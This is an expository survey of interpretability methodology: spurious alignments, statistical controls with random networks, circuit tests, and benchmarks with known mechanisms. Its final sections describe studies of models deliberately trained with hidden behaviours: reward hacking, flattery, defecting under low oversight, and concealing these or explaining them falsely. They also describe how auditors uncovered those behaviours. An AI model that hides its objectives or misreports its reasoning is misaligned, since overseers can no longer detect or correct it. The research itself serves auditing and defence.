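Let s = h₁ and t = h₂ − h₁. This map is linear and invertible but not a rotation. On the base input (1, 2, 3), s and t are both 3. Replacing s with 9, its value on the source input (4, 5, 1), and converting back gives h₁ = 9 and h₂ = 9 + 3 = 12, so the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts. The swap gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%, even though deleting h₁ would never change an answer. As in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, the swap moves information from a unit that has no effect on the output into one that controls it.

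In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in language models. They gave DAS slightly more freedom by adding a linear map on two coordinates after the rotation. In Pythia 1B, they could then make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, so that "the woman next to the counter" led to "are". No competent English speaker follows such a rule, and neither does the model in normal use.

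Their more worrying case concerns an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed, for instance in the MIB benchmark. In this algorithm, a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry a one. If Llama 3.1 8B works this way, giving 27 + 64 the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this change reliably, but the slightly more flexible map could. Removing the two coordinates that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%.

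This doesn't prove that the model ignores those coordinates, because other components may have compensated for the loss, as they often do after an ablation. Plotting the outputs gave a second reason to doubt the alignment. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, but moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, each prompt already lay in the region that produced its own answer. The model may still represent the carry in some non-linear form, so the experiment casts doubt on this alignment but not on every account that involves carrying.

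### Testing the map on new cases

Another reply is to require that the alignment generalise. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the main indirect-object experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on sentences with none of the training names, even their complex maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, non-linear maps still reached perfect IIA, and rotations reached fairly high IIA.

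This result weakens the objection considerably, because it distinguishes the trained model from the random one without limiting the map to rotations. The non-linear map's success with random weights seems to have depended on learning about particular names. Geiger and colleagues make a broader version of this argument in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that even a contrived map can show that a network implements an algorithm, in the minimal sense that researchers can use the map to control the network's output. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in situations that researchers did not use to find it.

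They add that Sutter and colleagues had trouble learning the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. The trouble was mainly with one algorithm for comparing pairs, which stored the first object itself and stayed near 50% IIA with every kind of map. For several other algorithms, Sutter and colleagues learned the maps well enough to fit random networks.

Testing an alignment on new cases is more informative when they differ more from the cases used to learn it. The map that linked gender to verbs also worked on sentences outside its training set, so ordinary held-out examples do not rule out a spurious alignment. A harder test for the first adder would be to learn the alignment on numbers below ten and then try it on numbers in the hundreds. Even that test would not reveal the problem in the second adder, because its misleading map works for all numbers. Finding that problem would require checking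 whether the network normally uses h₁.

### Finding the inputs that an explanation covers

A low or middling IIA may also mean that the algorithm is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to separate the two groups. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that an intervention doesn't fail just because the network can't do the task. They then test every pair of inputs in both directions, using each input once as the base and once as the source. If the algorithm predicts both outputs correctly, they connect the two inputs in a graph.

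If every pair of inputs in a group is connected, the explanation always works within that group. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, and a single stray failure would break it up, so Li and colleagues search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This guards against drawing a boundary that fits only the successes in the sample.

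In one test, Li and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The hypothesis was that the model works out the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name from that position. To test this, they swapped the whole residual stream vector at the last token in layer 15 among 512 prompts.

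Only 24% of all pairs were connected, but the failures had a pattern. With the statements numbered from 0 to 9, the explanation worked mostly when the answer was in statement 0, 1, 2 or 9, and it mostly failed for statements 3 to 8. A classifier that used only this position selected new prompts on which IIA was 90% and 81% of pairs were connected. The second figure is lower because a connection requires success in both directions. A classifier that used SAE features did better, with 98% IIA and 97% of pairs connected.

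An earlier study had found by hand that the positional account fails in the middle of the list. The new method recovered the same boundary from the interventions, and the classifiers showed that it held for new prompts of the same kind. The method does not explain how the model handles the middle statements, so researchers still need another hypothesis for those.

A high score within a group can also be trivial. In another test, Li and colleagues looked for the variable that Llama 3.1 8B uses to recall which language people speak in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it rose to about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so these high scores are weak evidence that the activation carries the language. Li and colleagues concluded that the alignment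 separated a few large clusters of cities and did not capture language in general. The group from the test with ten statements is more convincing because it includes four different positions, which means that many of its swaps had to change the answer to succeed.

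## Statistical controls and rival explanations

With their most flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues found a proposed algorithm even in networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which many other methods also produced plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

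A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested them without correcting for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. If a researcher runs 1,000 tests on pure noise and accepts every result with a p-value below 0.05, about 50 will pass.

The same thing can happen with a neural network. In the paper's example, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they found the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most, and correlated each one with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons, and they did not expect these correlations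 to survive that correction.

A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove a result like this, because activations produced by random weights still contain information about the input. "Awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations, so a probe can learn which word goes with which label.

### Four sources of error

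*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that have different remedies. Estimation error means that a result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or arose by chance among many tests. Misspecification means that no explanation of the kind under consideration fits well, as when researchers look for a single attention head behind a behavior that several heads produce together. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Finally, researchers may measure something other than what they claim, as when they show that a probe can read a property and report that the network computes it.

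In the random BERT example, the uncorrected correlations contain estimation error, and the measurement does not match the claim. More data reduces estimation error, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same data.

### Comparison networks that lack the mechanism

A computational null is a comparison network that lacks the mechanism in question, such as one with random weights, which researchers analyse in the same way as the real network. Suppose the real network scores T and researchers analyse B null networks. The p-value is

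p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If 100 random networks all score below the real one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four of them score at least as high, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Running fewer than 20 networks is generally not worthwhile, since even 19 cannot give a p-value below 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the network. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers also carry this information, but much of it comes from the token vectors and is still present after they pass through random layers. Claims about what the network has computed therefore need a comparison with random networks, not just with guessing.

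The test can also support a finding. In Pythia-160m, a linear probe could predict the locations of places from the vectors for their names. Before any layer had processed the vectors, the probe explained about 45% of the variance in location. This figure rose slightly through the layers of the trained network, but fell to about 38% by the last layer when researchers kept the same vectors and randomised the layers. By the final layers, the gap between the trained network and the randomised ones was large compared with the variation among the randomised ones. Training had added some information about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

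Different nulls answer different questions:

| Null | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Could the architecture and the input text produce this result without training? |
| Random layers with the trained token vectors | Is the information already in the token vectors? |
| One reinitialised block | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Random rotation of the activations | Is there anything special about these particular neurons? |
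| An early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) | Did the result appear before the network could do the task? |
| Shuffled labels | Would the analysis find a pattern in meaningless labels? |

A poorly chosen null can be useless. For example, rotating the activations is a poor control for a linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated directions and do equally well. Rotation is better suited to testing claims about single neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar comparison in BERT and found that random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

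### Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that seem to matter most to a network's answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which found that some maps still looked plausible after the network's weights were randomised. A map that looks much the same with random weights may mostly be tracing the objects in the photograph, so its plausibility is not evidence of what the network learned.

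Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the equivalent check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, which tests whether a description predicts the tokens that activate a feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As another control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation, and scores fell almost to chance.

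That control suggests why random networks do so well. If "stop" always starts from the same vector, even random layers will give it fairly recognisable activations, and a feature that activates only on "stop" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Features in the random networks mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens, a difference that the description scores did not reflect.

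Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues could tell them apart by description scores in one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their smallest model, but it narrowed as the models grew. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts in chess, such as a fork, need not be rare. They conclude that a high average description score is poor evidence that SAEs have learned something from a trained network, but not that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

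Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. In a looser version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The best of these SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and single-feature probing (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language people speak there.

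However, the looser version is less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. SAEs with a fully frozen part did clearly worse on editing, scoring about 0.6. In one design they explained about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the fully trained version. A frozen decoder matched full training on probing at one setting, but the probe uses only the encoder's output, and the encoder was still trained. The experiments show that some common scores are too easy to achieve, without showing that training an SAE is pointless.

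Korznikov and colleagues give a stronger reason to distrust reconstruction scores. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, some common and some rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common, and the best recovered 43%.

### Testing circuits against random circuits

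Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but that number is hard to judge without knowing how well other circuits would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with random ones in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They built each random circuit by following random paths from a model's input to its output until the circuit had a chosen number of connections, then tested whether the published circuit was more faithful to the model than at least 90% of the random ones.

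Suppose a published circuit beats 96 of 100 random ones. If its true rate of winning were exactly 90%, the number of wins would follow a binomial distribution, and the probability of 96 or more would be

p = Σ (from k = 96 to 100) C(100, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.024

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k comparisons the circuit wins. This is below 0.05, so the circuit passes. With 95 wins, p would be 0.058 and the circuit would fail, because a circuit with a true rate of 90% would do that well slightly too often.

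Shi and colleagues also devised stricter tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half the inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path.

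They applied these three standards to two circuits that engineers had built into transformers by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones. The hand-built circuits met all three. Among the discovered circuits, the induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

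| Discovered circuit | Inputs on which it beat the full model | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the main results list that circuit as minimal, while an appendix reports that fewer than half its connections clearly mattered. About half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed without much effect on faithfulness.

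No discovered circuit passed the equivalence test, but this test counts how often the circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that was very slightly worse on every input would fail. The independence test can be too easy to pass, because a circuit passes if the researchers fail to detect a relationship. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test would miss a real relationship, so the induction circuit's pass is only modest evidence.

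The discovered indirect-object and greater-than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The damage from removing a circuit was less informative. When the researchers replaced activations with values from an altered prompt, removing either of these two circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set activations to zero instead (zero ablation).

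Random circuits are also a weak baseline for a circuit found by searching for faithfulness. Outperforming them shows that the search did better than chance, but another search might have found a different circuit that fits just as well.

### Thousands of explanations that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for every way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that agreed with the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with 45,543 interpretations in total.

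They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 placements with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm, so IIA could not be used to choose among them.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and listed the four that fitted. Two of those four use the same neurons in the same way and differ only in whether one neuron is interpreted as "both inputs are 1" or "not both", which merely reverses the labels. The ambiguity about location is more serious, because either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could be the one that computes "A or B".

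Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

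Language models might allow fewer rival explanations, because they must use the same components for many tasks. A little evidence supports this. Training the small networks on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

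Explanations can fail to be unique for two reasons. The first is underspecification, where the observations leave several explanations open. It mainly affects predictive methods such as probes and SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example by limiting a probe's complexity. Sometimes better data would help more, such as a case with a male nurse, which Lee and colleagues' translation example lacks.

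Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own to produce the behavior. It mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery. For example, suppose a network's input X is 0 or 1, two hidden units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to zero leaves a circuit that works through the other alone. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, and preferring the smaller one doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size and play identical roles.

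A more informative intervention can solve this problem. If X is 0 and we force A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units. This example is easy because we know where the two pathways are. In a large network, a pathway may be active only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which intervention will reveal it.

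Whether a unique explanation is necessary depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Two accounts of a network may likewise predict its answers equally well. But someone who tried to disable the two-unit network after finding only A would switch off A and see no change.

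### How much results vary

Even a good explanation may depend on choices that researchers seldom consider part of it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, circuit-discovery methods can return different circuits after minor changes to the experiment, and circuits often fail to generalise. Retraining can also change the results. The second XOR network had the same design as the first, but the search found 59 perfect circuits in it instead of 85, and 114,230 interpretations instead of 45,543.

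The severity of a test can strongly affect its result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. It then compared the simplified network with the original by swapping some of the kept units' activations between two images, making the same swap in both networks. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

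### Stopping a test at any time

Researchers often watch a score as data come in and stop when it looks convincing. This makes an ordinary 95% confidence interval unreliable, because its 5% chance of missing the true value applies to one sample size fixed in advance, and each extra check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval for every sample size, with a 95% probability that all of the intervals contain the true value. Researchers can therefore stop whenever they like.

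The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible sample sizes. Let δ be the total chance of error and let every score lie between 0 and 1. After n tests, the interval extends this far on either side of the average:

bₙ = √(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The δₙ sum to δ, so the chance of ever making an error is at most δ. After 1,000 tests with δ = 0.05, bₙ is about 0.095. An interval for a sample size fixed in advance would extend only 0.043, so allowing early stopping makes the result less precise.

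A better method uses imaginary bets. To test whether the true average could be 0.9, a researcher starts with $1 and bets on each new score in a game that is fair if the average is 0.9. If it is, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so the researcher can reject 0.9 whenever the money reaches $20. If every score is 1 and the researcher bets half the money each time, each test multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.05, and it passes $20 after 62 tests. Unlike the simple formula, the betting method takes into account how much scores vary, so it works quickly when they vary little.

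Asiaee tested circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by patching a circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run and measuring how much of the normal logit difference returned. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that a 13-head circuit recovered at least 90% of the difference on average, while the simple formula needed 1,875. In simulations that checked the results after every ten tests, both kinds of interval contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level.

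Researchers can also test interventions that seem likely to fail more often, then reweight the results to avoid biasing the average. If they sample one kind of intervention four times as often as planned, they give each of its results a quarter of the weight. In Asiaee's experiments, however, ordinary random sampling had the lowest median number of tests, both for confirming high fidelity and for ruling it out. Researchers who test many circuits and report the best one still need a correction, such as dividing δ by the number of circuits.

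Asiaee's method requires scores between 0 and 1, so a patch that restores 300% of the logit difference counts the same as one that restores 100%. A precise average also does not show which circuit is right. A three-head circuit recovered 96.4% on average and the 13-head circuit 97.2%, so both passed the 95% threshold.

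## Tests on networks whose workings are known

Nobody can check directly which of Asiaee's two circuits is closer to the truth, because nobody knows everything that GPT-2 small does on the indirect-object task. Researchers can instead test their methods on a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Using an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors, they could record or disable any transistor while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

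Researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether three games still ran. Losing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any of 1,565 others made no difference. Losing some of the rest stopped only one game, even though no transistor is specific to a game. Each helps with some simple function such as addition, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because that game stopped without it.

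Recordings were also misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five examples in Jonas and Kording's paper have no direct role in setting that brightness. Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, gave mixed results. It correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, but it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

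Electrical engineering students learn that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, using adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods revealed this hierarchy, even with a complete wiring diagram and recordings from every transistor. This was partly because each game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think disabling transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation.

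### Compiling a program into weights

To test their methods, interpretability researchers build neural networks that deliberately contain a known mechanism or hidden behaviour. The most direct way is to generate the weights with a program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) compiles code in RASP, a small programming language, into the weights of a transformer. Operations on single tokens become MLP layers, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads.

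One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it first marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the network compiled from this program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions, one of which holds the marks and another the fractions. The first MLP computes the marks and the second attention layer averages them, so an explanation that located the marks in an attention head would be wrong.

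The workings of a compiled network are known for certain, but the network is unnatural because most of its weights are zero and every variable has its own dimension, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to fix this by training a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" counter still worked with six dimensions. A compressed sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but it seemed to store each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each position, so the original code no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

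Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover a program's code from its compiled weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same job as the originals. The 30% figure is the safer measure of how often it recovered the mechanism, because different programs can do the same job.

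### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more natural networks by training them to follow a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a component of a transformer and then trained the transformer with three losses. One rewards correct answers. The other two use interchange interventions, where V is one of the algorithm's variables and b is the base input:

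L_interchange = Σ Loss(algorithm's output after swapping V, network's output after swapping V's component)

L_strict = Σ Loss(correct answer for b, network's output after swapping an unassigned component)

The interchange loss makes each assigned component perform its part of the computation. Without the strict loss, some of the computation could still run through other components. Gupta and colleagues trained their main networks until every swap on the validation data had the intended result.

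The collection has 86 networks, 85 with circuits from Tracr programs and one with a simplified indirect-object circuit. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do, but each network is tiny and performs only one task. It is also slightly less certain which components each network uses, because some components outside the circuit mattered under zero ablation, though none did under mean ablation. This may be because the strict loss allows an unassigned component to add a constant to the output.

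Gupta and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison based on circuits found by hand had found no clear difference between the two. Ordinary attribution patching did badly, but a version with integrated gradients, which measures the slope at several points between two inputs instead of only one, did about as well as ACDC.

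This ranking may partly reflect how the researchers planted the circuits. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. Subnetwork probing and attribution patching both rely on gradients, so they might do better on networks trained differently.

### Planting a hidden behaviour

Researchers can also train a large model to behave in a particular way and then see whether an auditor discovers the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half the models on chats that demonstrated the behaviour and half on fictional documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to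 confess. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, type of training data and method.

The training data determine the intended behaviour, and tests confirmed that every model showed it more than the original Llama did. Researchers can therefore check an auditor's guess about what a model does, but they don't know which circuit produces the behaviour. These are full-sized chat models, so in most respects they are far more natural than a compiled program. The planted behaviour is less natural, because it comes from a short, narrow course of extra training.

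### MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods mainly on ordinary language models, because networks with known answers are small or specialised. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Only a fifth model, an InterpBench-style network for the indirect-object task, has a known circuit. For the other four, a high score means only that a circuit or variable predicts the results of interventions well, since there is no known circuit to compare it with.

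In the circuit track, each method ranks a model's connections or components, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. The benchmark measures faithfulness, f, by the logit difference, scaled so that 0 is a fully ablated model and 1 is the full model. If k is the share of connections kept, the two metrics are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Higher is better for the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and lower is better for the circuit–model distance (CMD). Suppose every circuit from one method has f = 1, while every circuit from another has f = 1.6 because the method finds components that promote the right answer but leaves out those that work against it, such as GPT-2's Negative Name Movers. The first method has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, and the second has a CPR of 1.6 and a CMD of 0.6. The second method scores better on CPR even though its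 circuits match the model less closely.

Attribution patching with integrated gradients, applied to connections, did best on average. The methods ranked rather differently when tested against the known circuit. That test used AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks the true circuit's connections above all others.

| Method, for the indirect-object task | Known circuit: AUROC | GPT-2 small: CMD | Qwen 2.5: CMD |
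|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Patching each connection produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores at finding the true circuit in a network where it is known. Information flow routes, which compare what one component writes with what the next reads, found the known circuit as well as a leading method did but scored far worse on faithfulness. One small network is too little evidence to settle which ranking to trust, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for patching, which is slow. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to use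 faithfulness to judge whether a method finds the right circuit.

The causal-variable track starts from a proposed algorithm and tests how well a method locates one of its variables. Most tasks use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). These are the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers:

| Method | Position of the right choice | Carry in addition | Country of a city |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
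| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 77% | 54% | 58% |
| Single entries of the activation vector | 66% | 47% | 53% |
| SAE features | 58% | 38% | 50% |
| Whole activation vector | 46% | 35% | 47% |

Mueller and colleagues call the single entries "neurons", though here they belong to the residual stream, not an MLP. SAE features did no better than these entries, in line with earlier tests in which SAEs did worse than simpler tools. DAS had an advantage because it learns its directions from the proposed algorithm, whereas the other methods only choose among existing features. Because the model's actual algorithm is unknown, the low scores for carrying could mean either that the methods missed the variable or that the model doesn't have one.

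Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team averaged the scores of several circuit-finding methods and raised the CPR on GPT-2 small from 1.85, for integrated gradients over inputs, to 2.43. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. Non-linear maps did better at locating variables, but Sutter and colleagues have shown that such maps can fit algorithms that a network doesn't use. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduced an unsupervised method that beat SAEs by up to 15 points on the multiple-choice task, so the weak SAE scores don't mean that every method that learns features without labels performs poorly.

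The ranking of methods still depends on the metric. In September 2026, the method from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) led the official circuit leaderboard. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared it with a new method, JunTaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task. The Matryoshka method had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the model's own logit difference. On the sum of 1 − CMD over all 12 combinations, where a perfect score is 12, JunTaLearner scored 9.1 and the Matryoshka method scored 1.0.

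### Blind audits

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to audit the model without telling them what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. The study also introduced a way to get around the concealment, in which auditors make the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model trained to hide something as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

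Four teams are too few to show which methods led to success, and a team that knows the answer cannot repeat the test. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. The agent questions a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

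The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best tools were black-box ones, which use only the target's inputs and outputs, combined with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for the agent. With these tools, success rose to 58.0% when the target continued plain text, 53.2% when it wrote user messages, and 51.6% when it was given the first words of its answers. Without the helper, the same three techniques were no better than chat.

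White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped on some models and hurt on others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, which was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by about 3.5 points. SAEs and the logit lens added little overall, but SAEs did help with models that opposed AI regulation. When the agent saw features about regulation and asked about them, success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same models.

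This comparison partly reflects how Sheshadri and colleagues built the tools. The helper model could follow the agent's hints, while the SAE tool always used activations from the same 50 general prompts. The agent also failed to follow up on good evidence. On models that cheated on coding tests, SAE features pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding and puzzles.

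Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, looked more directly at what internal methods add to questioning. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten pieces of information. For instance, a model might defect only when oversight is low and logging is off. When prompted for a reason, some models gave the true rule and some gave a false one, while others had no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Let D be those decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output and Y the answer to a new question X. For a perfect predictor, the most that W can add to accuracy is

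gain ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W gives about Y beyond everything else the predictor has. If that is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule truthfully, there is little left for a tool to add.

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any method that examined its internals. When they were missing or false, using gradients to measure how strongly each piece of information affected the answer added 3 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most readouts mainly reflected which information was in the prompt rather than which information determined the answer.

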